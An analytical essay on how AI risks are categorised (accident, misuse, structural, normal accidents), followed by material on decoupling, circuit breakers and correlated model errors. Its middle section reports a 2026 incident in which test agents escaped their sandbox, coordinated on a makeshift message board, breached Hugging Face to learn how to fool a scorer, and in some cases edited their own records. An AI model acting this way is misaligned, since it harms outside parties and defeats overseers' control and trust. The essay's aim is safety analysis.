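In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing existential risks from AI ("x-risks"), such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. He thought most of these risks were structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, so he expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stopped them. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes a company that knew of a danger and went ahead, because the first suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and the second suggests that someone intended it.

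Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied to Krueger that people get blamed for accidents all the time. He pointed out that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald added that in aviation "accident" means only an unplanned and undesired loss, which he remembered as roughly Leveson's definition. Olivier Coutu gave a counterexample from road safety, where specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

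Byrnes made a better argument than the one about usage when he said he wanted a way to distinguish catastrophes that an AI system's builders intended from those they did not. Newcomers often assume that the danger must come from someone who deliberately uses AI to kill, and it is hard to explain the unintended kind to them without a word for it. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident" and suggested "unintentional" as a better term in most cases. He objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed with him on that. If two countries fought a war with AI systems that did what their generals wanted, and everyone died in the crossfire, Byrnes would not call it either an accident or misuse.

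The law makes finer distinctions than accident and misuse. A commenter on an earlier post about structural risk listed five: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (the person knew there was a chance of harm), negligence (the person should have known), and an accident that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The Uber engineers' decision belongs somewhere in the middle of this list, and so does most of what Krueger feared. Courts have to decide what people knew in order to apportion legal responsibility, but the simple division between accident and misuse leaves this out.

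Other words have drawbacks too. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion with Krueger, doubted that "recklessness" would work, because a researcher who heard the term might notice that she didn't feel reckless and conclude that she had no reason to worry.

Krueger's complaint applies more strongly to the phrase "normal accident" than to "accident" alone. Someone who doesn't know Perrow's definition will probably take the phrase to mean that the harm was unavoidable. Perrow withheld the label from disasters he blamed on avoidable mistakes, but a company that has to explain a disaster has an obvious reason to apply it more loosely.

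### Does "structural" excuse everyone?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the opposite worry in his reply to Krueger. He said that when a product causes harm, the word "accident" tends to invite blame, as when people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing. "Structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but feared that people who heard "accident" would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

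Some later work gives Shah's worry substance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that AI organisations may drift toward failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics, and that they can do so while completing every safety process. The paper may well be right that nobody in such an organisation means harm, but the organisation can still be negligent, for instance if its leaders let standards slip when they had the means to notice.

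The Uber case suggests that we can explain an accident structurally and still blame people for it. The engineers did not create the pressure they worked under. Executives decided which results to reward, so a structural explanation gives us a reason to examine their conduct as well as the engineers'. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves include legal liability among the ways to change structural pressures. We excuse everyone when we blame "the incentives" without asking who set them and who could have changed them. In an arms race between states, though, there may be no such person, and governments may have to coordinate, which is one argument for a joint slowdown.

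A technical plan that Shah helped to write shows how a developer can use these categories to limit its task. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI system to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
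- Mistakes: the system does harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and a change to one person's behaviour, one system's goals or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The last definition is close to the 2019 counterfactual, and Dafoe co-authored both works. A summary in the plan describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault", which is nearly the connotation Shah had warned about. Shah and colleagues then leave these risks out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. That is a fair limit for a technical paper, and they say some of their work would help regulators too, but the plan leaves the competitive pressure on Google DeepMind for others to deal with.

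Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce them. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Perrow would have agreed about a component failure like this one, but not about system accidents. The plan may give normal accidents little attention, since they fall somewhere between the two areas it sets aside. Two of the measures it recommends against mistakes would still help: keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes, and deploying them in stages.

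### A perspective or a category?

Some of the confusion comes from treating structural risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, explain that it is primarily a perspective that people can apply to any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and also had structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone therefore see no sense in asking what share of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" deserves. They would instead ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Krueger recommended their post as a primer, although his own claim that most existential risk from AI is structural is the sort they warn against.

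Clarke and Whittlestone do find two categories useful: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and risks that seem to have little to do with AI but that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war that begins because submarines are no longer safe. In a comment below the post, its author went further and said that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. Sorting cases by which was "mostly" responsible seemed unclear and unnecessary to the author.

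Others have kept the three categories. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, lists accident, misuse and structural risks and states that organisations that develop and deploy AI need to manage them. An organisation can test its own products and screen its own users, but it cannot by itself manage a structural risk such as a race with competitors, because they may carry on if it slows down.

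Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks according to where the chain of causes begins:

- Antecedent structural causes come before the AI system does its harm. A company might release an unsafe model because it fears its competitors, or developers might publish a model's full details because openness is the custom in their field.
- Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is social media algorithms that, as many believe, push users toward more extreme views.
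- Deleterious feedback loops occur when causes reinforce one another. Companies hurry to keep up with rivals, states invest because they fear other states, and the public money makes the companies hurry more.

He admits that the first two categories involve a chicken-and-egg problem, since technology and society keep changing each other. He identifies trust, power and incentives as the underlying forces and traces them from individuals up to the whole world. He recommends simulations and scenario exercises to find the best places to intervene.

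The feedback loops are the most useful part of this scheme because they explain why a remedy at one point may not last. If a company becomes more cautious but its rivals' behaviour and its investors' demands stay the same, the pressure on it will return. The other categories are too broad to guide policy much. Kilian counts the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an antecedent AI system cause, though it is also a standard example of misuse. Either way, the obvious remedy is to keep the capability away from people who would misuse it.

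Paz suggests a more practical procedure than assigning each AI system to a fixed category. Regulators would map who is involved, how decisions are distributed, where incentives conflict, and which feedback loops increase or reduce harm. They would then look for places where a small intervention could have a large effect. In the Uber case, one such place would have been the decision to allow a car onto the road with its emergency brake off.

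### The categories in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories that resemble accident, misuse and structure. It covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. The report recommends no policies, but nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it, so its vocabulary is likely to spread.

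| Category | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| **Malfunctions** | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| **Systemic risks** | Effects on the labour market, threats to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so officials who use it may be talking about different things. Bengio and colleagues also say that their categories can overlap and don't cover every risk.

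Their third category covers only one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions, the effect of AI on society. The pressure on developers to put speed before safety appears in their chapter on risk management, as an obstacle to dealing with the other risks. This makes sense in a catalogue of harms, since competition is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. But a government that wrote one policy for each listed risk could end up with none for the race between developers.

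A normal accident would probably count as a malfunction, because that category includes systems that behave in unexpected and harmful ways. The word is slightly misleading, since every model involved might do what its designers expected. Bengio and colleagues warn that because AI agents act autonomously, people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. Agents also blur the line between malicious use and malfunction. Breaking into a computer network is malicious use if a person orders the agent to do it, but a malfunction if the agent does it unasked.

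## Were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 inevitable or preventable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published that August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

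### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to collaborate, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server.

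The trouble had begun two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on that server asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through it, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found, informed the vendor and resumed testing on July 7.

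Agents reached the internet again the next day and started a new message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. Agents got into the company's production systems on July 11, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

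Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company. According to METR, their main aim was to learn how ExploitGym scored them. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained improperly. They wanted to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

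Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, after agents had begun attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff connected the two events on July 20, nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

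The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on outside services. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never went into use. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The breach was serious but far from a catastrophe by Perrow's measure, since nobody died. Hugging Face and its users resembled the bystanders who concerned him, because they had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

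### Other break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30, in which its models had breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Further cases involving OpenAI's agents emerged in September, according to an essay in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

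| Who ran the tests | Setting | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | Cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face |
| **Anthropic, disclosed July 30** | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests, going back to April | Models breached three organisations |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Cybersecurity tests | Agents from companies other than OpenAI used improvised message boards |
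| **OpenAI, reported in September** | Other evaluations | Agents communicated through an old wiki and attacked a software repository |

Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving the UK institute and the testing contractor Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

All these cases happened during tests, when developers often relax the safeguards that protect the public. None required a person with malicious intent. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they had paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing, compared with those of widespread use.

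The pattern also casts doubt on part of OpenAI's explanation. Its report attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The exact combination may have been rare, but agents at several organisations went outside the bounds of their tests within a few months. The cause could be something the models have in common or precautions that the whole industry neglected, and the number of cases alone is not enough to determine which.

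### The comparison with the Morris worm

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident at Hugging Face to the Morris worm. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators, mostly strangers to one another, improvised a defence, and the shock led to the creation of a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The essay argues that we should expect such incidents as technology becomes more complicated, and should even welcome them, because a mild accident gives institutions time to prepare for deliberate attacks.

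The comparison with the Morris worm fits the consequences better than the cause. In both cases, an experiment showed what a malicious person could do with the same methods, and the damage was tolerable. But a commission at Cornell concluded that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for what his program might do, which suggests that the accident was avoidable. A single bug in a program designed to spread is also closer to a component failure than to an unforeseen interaction of several failures. Morris lost control within hours, whereas OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first forbidden internet access and the attack.

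The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that every organisation that gives agents credentials, tools and network access is setting up "its own small chemical plant", whose mistakes can harm strangers. The comparison draws on the kind of industry Perrow studied, but the Alliance does not call such accidents unavoidable. Its claim is about who is exposed to harm, and it would be true even if every such accident were preventable.

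### Was it negligence?

Narayanan and Kapoor report that security practitioners mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. OpenAI's own report contains plenty of evidence for this view. Many test runs used the same credential for the package server, and staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

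In OpenAI's defence, its staff took the incident seriously after the server crashed and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The agents then found a different one that nobody had reported before. But OpenAI could tell that its agents looked for weaknesses without knowing about that one, so after June the sensible assumption was that they would find another.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that known precautions would have prevented this incident, but they do not conclude that the problem is solved. They distinguish alignment, which means changing the AI system itself so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which means measures outside the system, such as restricting what it can reach. In their view, existing control methods were good enough for the agents of July 2026, but more capable agents will need better ones, and the research to develop them needs funding. They also want companies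 to be liable for what their agents do. They concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" differently from Perrow's normal accident argument. It means that AI will spread, and that people can govern it, much as with earlier general-purpose technologies. This is nearly the opposite of Perrow's view of nuclear power. But the paper's forecast is compatible with some of his argument, because if control has to keep pace with capability indefinitely, it will probably fall behind at times.

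### Was it a failure of alignment?

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many AI safety researchers instead see the incident mainly as evidence that developers cannot yet give agents the right goals, and they expect this problem to become more dangerous as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last.

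The strongest support comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR found that many had recognised the attack as out of scope, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they might not have considered their behaviour to be cheating. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But when METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, it found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

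OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. Its systems had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks in unintended ways, and in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

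This evidence shows an alignment failure, but it does not show that better alignment was the only remedy. The weak barriers would not have mattered that week if the agents had respected the limits of their task, but stronger barriers would also have meant much less harm from agents willing to cross them. Vivek Haldar argues for emphasizing the barriers in a blog post subtitled "A Systems Problem More Than an Alignment Problem" (*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*). Both failures mattered, so the dispute is about where additional money or time would do the most good, and Narayanan and Kapoor would spend it on control.

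One of OpenAI's experiments suggests why it would be unwise to rely on alignment alone. When researchers gave the models the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's public products, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests, though OpenAI calls the work preliminary. Even if the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, from 700 to seven, that might still have been too many, because in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

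### Perrow's test

Whether "normal accident" is the right name depends on three questions drawn from Perrow's theory.

The interaction was probably not foreseeable in early May, when it would have taken unusual imagination to predict that agents would turn a package server into a message board. By July, agents had already done so, reached the internet and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had therefore already seen much of its combination of failures, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had never faced theirs.

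Some of the agents' behaviour was still surprising. Agents divided up the work, and some gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others spent days trying to satisfy the imaginary scorer. These interactions help explain why the attack grew so large, but people could have prevented the attack without predicting them.

The package server is the best evidence for Perrow's argument. OpenAI had installed it partly so that test machines would not have to contact the internet directly, but, as Dubach puts it, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." The server was a safety device that became a source of danger, like the zirconium sheet at the Fermi reactor. Safeguards in commercial AI models also got in the way later, when they blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.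 Ingram recounts in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* that the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

Some of the operators saw what was happening, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not realise what it meant. This is a failure of the organisation more than an effect of the technology. Three Mile Island's operators had misleading instruments, while the agents at OpenAI wrote out much of their reasoning in words, which nobody was reading.

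Whoever was on call at OpenAI on June 27 could have halted the run without understanding the agents' plans. Reading all the transcripts would have been hard, since they were often millions of tokens long. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and still had to rely on AI systems to examine them. But Perrow's dilemma hardly arises here, because a test, unlike a reactor, has a safe state, and halting the run would have caused some delay.

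Whether the attack spread too fast to stop depends on whose response we mean. Once agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's workers, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of its machines in under 13 hours, which was very fast for a company that had no warning. OpenAI had much longer, since the attack came 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access, two weeks after the alert of June 27, and three days after agents got back online in July. Events became tightly coupled only at the end of the chain, and intervening would have been easiest at the beginning, when the coupling was still loose.

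On this evidence, the first appearance of the message board has something in common with a system accident, but calling the attack on Hugging Face one would excuse too much. Several people had seen the danger, there was time to act, and stopping was safe. The attack also fails the test of effort in Perrow's 2012 essay.

### The missing controls

Analysts using system safety would instead ask which limits nobody enforced, and why. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts Leveson's version of this approach to AI. STAMP is her model of accidents, and STPA is the analysis method based on it. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then map who or what controls each part of the system. They look for actions and omissions that would be unsafe, and for reasons these might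 occur. A controller may have the wrong rules, a mistaken picture of the process, poor sensors, weak means of intervention, or too much delay.

Barrett and colleagues wrote seven months before the attack, but their method fits it well. The loss was the theft of data from an outside company. The hazard, which existed from late May, was a test agent with access to systems outside its test. An essay on Leveson's work, also titled *Engineering a Safer World*, suggests checking whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act. The following analysis applies those four checks to OpenAI's account.

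| Function | What OpenAI had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | Alerts about unusual network activity and logins | Routine monitoring of agents' reasoning during tests |
| **Understanding** | Responders who had seen the message board | A reliable way to tell the leaders of incident response what it meant |
| **Deciding** | On-call staff who advised on whether to stop | Clear rules on when to stop and who decides |
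| **Acting** | Staff who could end test runs | A tool to halt all tests of one kind at once |

OpenAI has begun to fill these gaps. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue. It is probably the most valuable change in the report, because it would work even when responders do not understand what they are seeing.

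OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, so it knew about this control but had not extended it to these tests. This weakens the objection that after any accident someone can name a control that would have stopped it, just as a believer in normal accidents can always find some complexity. The table above would be much less convincing if it listed only controls invented later.

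The method also has limits. Barrett and colleagues developed their framework for a single, simple control loop and left systems with several AI agents for future work, but the July attack involved hundreds of agents. They also say the framework does not try to solve alignment. Analysts can treat training as a control loop that gave agents the wrong feedback, which fairly describes what OpenAI found, but doing so does not show how to specify the right feedback.

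AI agents are also difficult to control because, unlike a chemical plant, they can search for flaws in their own safeguards. The *Engineering a Safer World* essay points out that an agent can "act back" on the people and systems meant to control it. On July 19, for instance, agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A control that is adequate today may therefore fail against a more capable agent even if nobody neglects it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate this problem from the question of whether someone could have prevented the July attack.

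### What the record leaves out

The evidence about negligence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, the company accused of it. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR saw dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the events in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

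We do not know why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, or what they thought could go wrong. We also do not know what the internal team did after it noticed the forbidden internet access in May. If someone reported it and a manager decided that the tests could not wait, the case for negligence becomes much stronger. If the report was overlooked among thousands of harmless anomalies, Perrow's account of operators who cannot recognise a warning becomes more plausible. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response process separately.

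The evidence about alignment has gaps too. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, though METR found only small-scale trials of this. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that a full inquiry establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. OpenAI's report partly answers these questions from the company's own data, but nobody outside the company has checked the answers.

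It is also unclear how much worse the attack could have been. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR does not know why. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access the next day. If a safeguard stopped the agents, OpenAI's defences were better than they look, but if the cause was an unrelated fault, luck helped limit the attack.

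## Can AI systems be decoupled?

Decoupling means adding slack, separation, delay or variety so that a failure stays where it began. Perrow and his critics in system safety both recommend it. Unlike most safety measures, it lets designers limit how far a failure spreads without foreseeing the failure itself. People can decouple many AI systems, since they choose what each model connects to and how fast it may act, but this usually makes the systems slower. Variety among models, the form of decoupling that researchers have measured most closely, also gives less protection than one would expect from the number of models.

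### Delays, limits, barriers and halts

The housing office whose agents paid hundreds of bills twice in one night could have contained the error in several ways.

| Measure | In the housing office | Why the failure stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay and human checkpoints** | Payments wait until a clerk approves them in the morning | The clerk can cancel duplicates before any money leaves |
| **Limits on speed and autonomy** | Agents may make five payments an hour, and only to known suppliers | The error repeats slowly |
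| **Separation of networks and permissions** | Each agent keeps its own memory, and only one can reach the bank | One agent's improvised rule does not reach the others |
| **Automatic halt** | Access to the bank closes when a day's payments reach twice the usual total | Payments stop even if nobody is watching |

A delay helps only if someone recognises the error before it ends, but a limit works even if nobody notices. At five payments an hour, the agents can make at most 60 in a twelve-hour night, whatever has gone wrong.

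Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for separation. They expect AI systems in closed settings, or with few outside connections, to pose less severe risks because a failure has fewer paths to other systems. They are especially concerned about feedback loops, such as a power cut that takes down the internet, which can cause further power cuts. Similarly, if AI controlled the water that cools the data centres it runs on, one failure could lead to another. Their evidence comes mostly from other kinds of network, but the reasoning applies to any system in which failures travel along connections. Permissions also limit how much damage an AI system can do. The agent in AIhub's example could not have deleted a company's live systems if it had only had permission to read them.

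### How a stock-market circuit breaker works

The best-known automatic halt is the circuit breaker used by American stock exchanges. According to Fortune's *wall street circuit breakers explained* (2020), the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of 1987. They stop trading when prices fall so fast that the market may run out of buyers. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds, each a percentage fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies since the previous day's close.

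| Level | Fall in the index | If it closed at 5,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| **2** | 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| **3** | 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. If the index keeps falling after a Level 1 halt, the next one comes when it is down 13 percent. During a halt, traders can cancel orders or enter new ones for the auction that reopens each stock. NYSE's options markets also stop, which keeps the selling from moving there.

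The breaker tripped on March 9, 2020, when the index fell 7 percent, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The episode shows that the breaker stops trading during a sharp fall, but not how prices would have moved without it.

A circuit breaker suits Perrow's problem because it halts trading without anyone having to know why prices are falling or decide whether to stop. On June 27, 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the tests, and they let them continue.

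Choosing a threshold is harder for AI agents, because no single number describes their condition the way the S&P 500 describes the market. A developer could count failed logins, commands per minute or connections to unfamiliar servers, but all of these also rise during ordinary work. If the threshold is too low, staff will tire of false alarms and disable the breaker, much as Uber's engineers turned off an emergency brake they considered too sensitive.

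The exchanges' rules have gaps too. A fall of 7 or 13 percent late in the afternoon does not halt trading, and *5 things you should know about*, a guide to the circuit breakers by the trading firm Optiver, notes that they do not apply in extended trading hours. A halt also requires a safe state to stop in. Investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital that stops its AI system at night needs another way to treat its patients.

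### Ten hospitals

When organisations use different algorithms, a flaw in one algorithm affects fewer of them. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the opposite case, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one pest can destroy everything a farmer has planted if it is all a single crop. In Perrow's terms, a shared model is a possible source of common-mode failure.

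Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that has a 2 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails that day is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If all ten hospitals use one model that fails everywhere at once, failures occur on only 2 percent of days, but they affect every hospital. In the third row of the table, the hospitals use different models but share some weakness, such as a common cloud provider, that accounts for a tenth of each hospital's failures.

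| | Days when at least one fails | Days when five or more fail | Average failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten independent systems** | 18% | Fewer than one in a million | 0.2 |
| **One shared model** | 2% | 2% (one in 50) | 0.2 |
| **Different models, one shared weakness** | 17% | 0.2% (one in 500) | 0.2 |

Variety replaces rare large failures with frequent small ones, without reducing the average number of failures. This helps only if harm grows faster than the number of systems that fail at once. For hospitals it probably does. If one of ten hospitals has a system failure, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if all ten fail at once, the ambulances have nowhere to go. If ten offices send out misworded letters, the harm from each office adds up, so variety helps little.

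In the third row, a shared weakness that causes only a tenth of the failures makes a large failure more than 2,000 times as likely as it would be with independent systems. The benefit of using different models therefore depends on how independently they fail.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more similar outcomes. In the paper's tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more similar, so separate models trained on the same data may fail in the same way. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and depended heavily on the method of adaptation, so two products built on one model may still fail differently.

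In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13 percent and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

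Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how closely their failures are linked, because a misleading question can lead unrelated models to the same wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating from other models how attractive each wrong answer was. They studied 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks. They also measured how different the models were by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. Shared error averaged 0.167 among the least different pairs and 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

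By this measure, choosing dissimilar models could roughly halve the excess of shared mistakes, but even the most dissimilar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict. When Tieman and Markou instead ranked the pairs by differences in the meaning of their answers, shared error fell only from 0.141 to 0.139. A buyer who picks two models because their answers differ in meaning may gain no protection against shared mistakes.

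AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an artefact of the different sources.

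### Can several models check one another?

Engineers also use variety within a single system by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote on their outputs. The vote corrects an error only if most versions avoid it. Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate teams often fail on the same inputs, partly because the teams misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

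In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in AI-written code. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. On average, 65.9 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would. The share rose to 71.8 percent on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful.

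A vote among five programs raised reliability (the chance of passing every test) from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24 percent. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference, so an organisation that wants variety has to use different models.

Even so, groups of programs from a single model were more reliable, at 0.94, than mixed groups. Voting added so little that the individual programs were probably better to begin with. Replacing a good model with a poor one for variety can therefore make a system worse.

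These studies give mixed evidence on whether progress will make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The first study compared the wrong answers models chose and the second compared program failures, and most of the models in both are well behind the current frontier. None of the studies measured the chance that ten hospitals' systems would fail on the same day, but they make the first row of the hospital table look unrealistic for language models.

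### The case for a shared model

The best-known theoretical work on monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), is about hiring. It shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions without any sudden failure, even if it is more accurate than its alternatives in each individual case. If every employer relies on the same ranking, they all overlook the good candidates it underrates.

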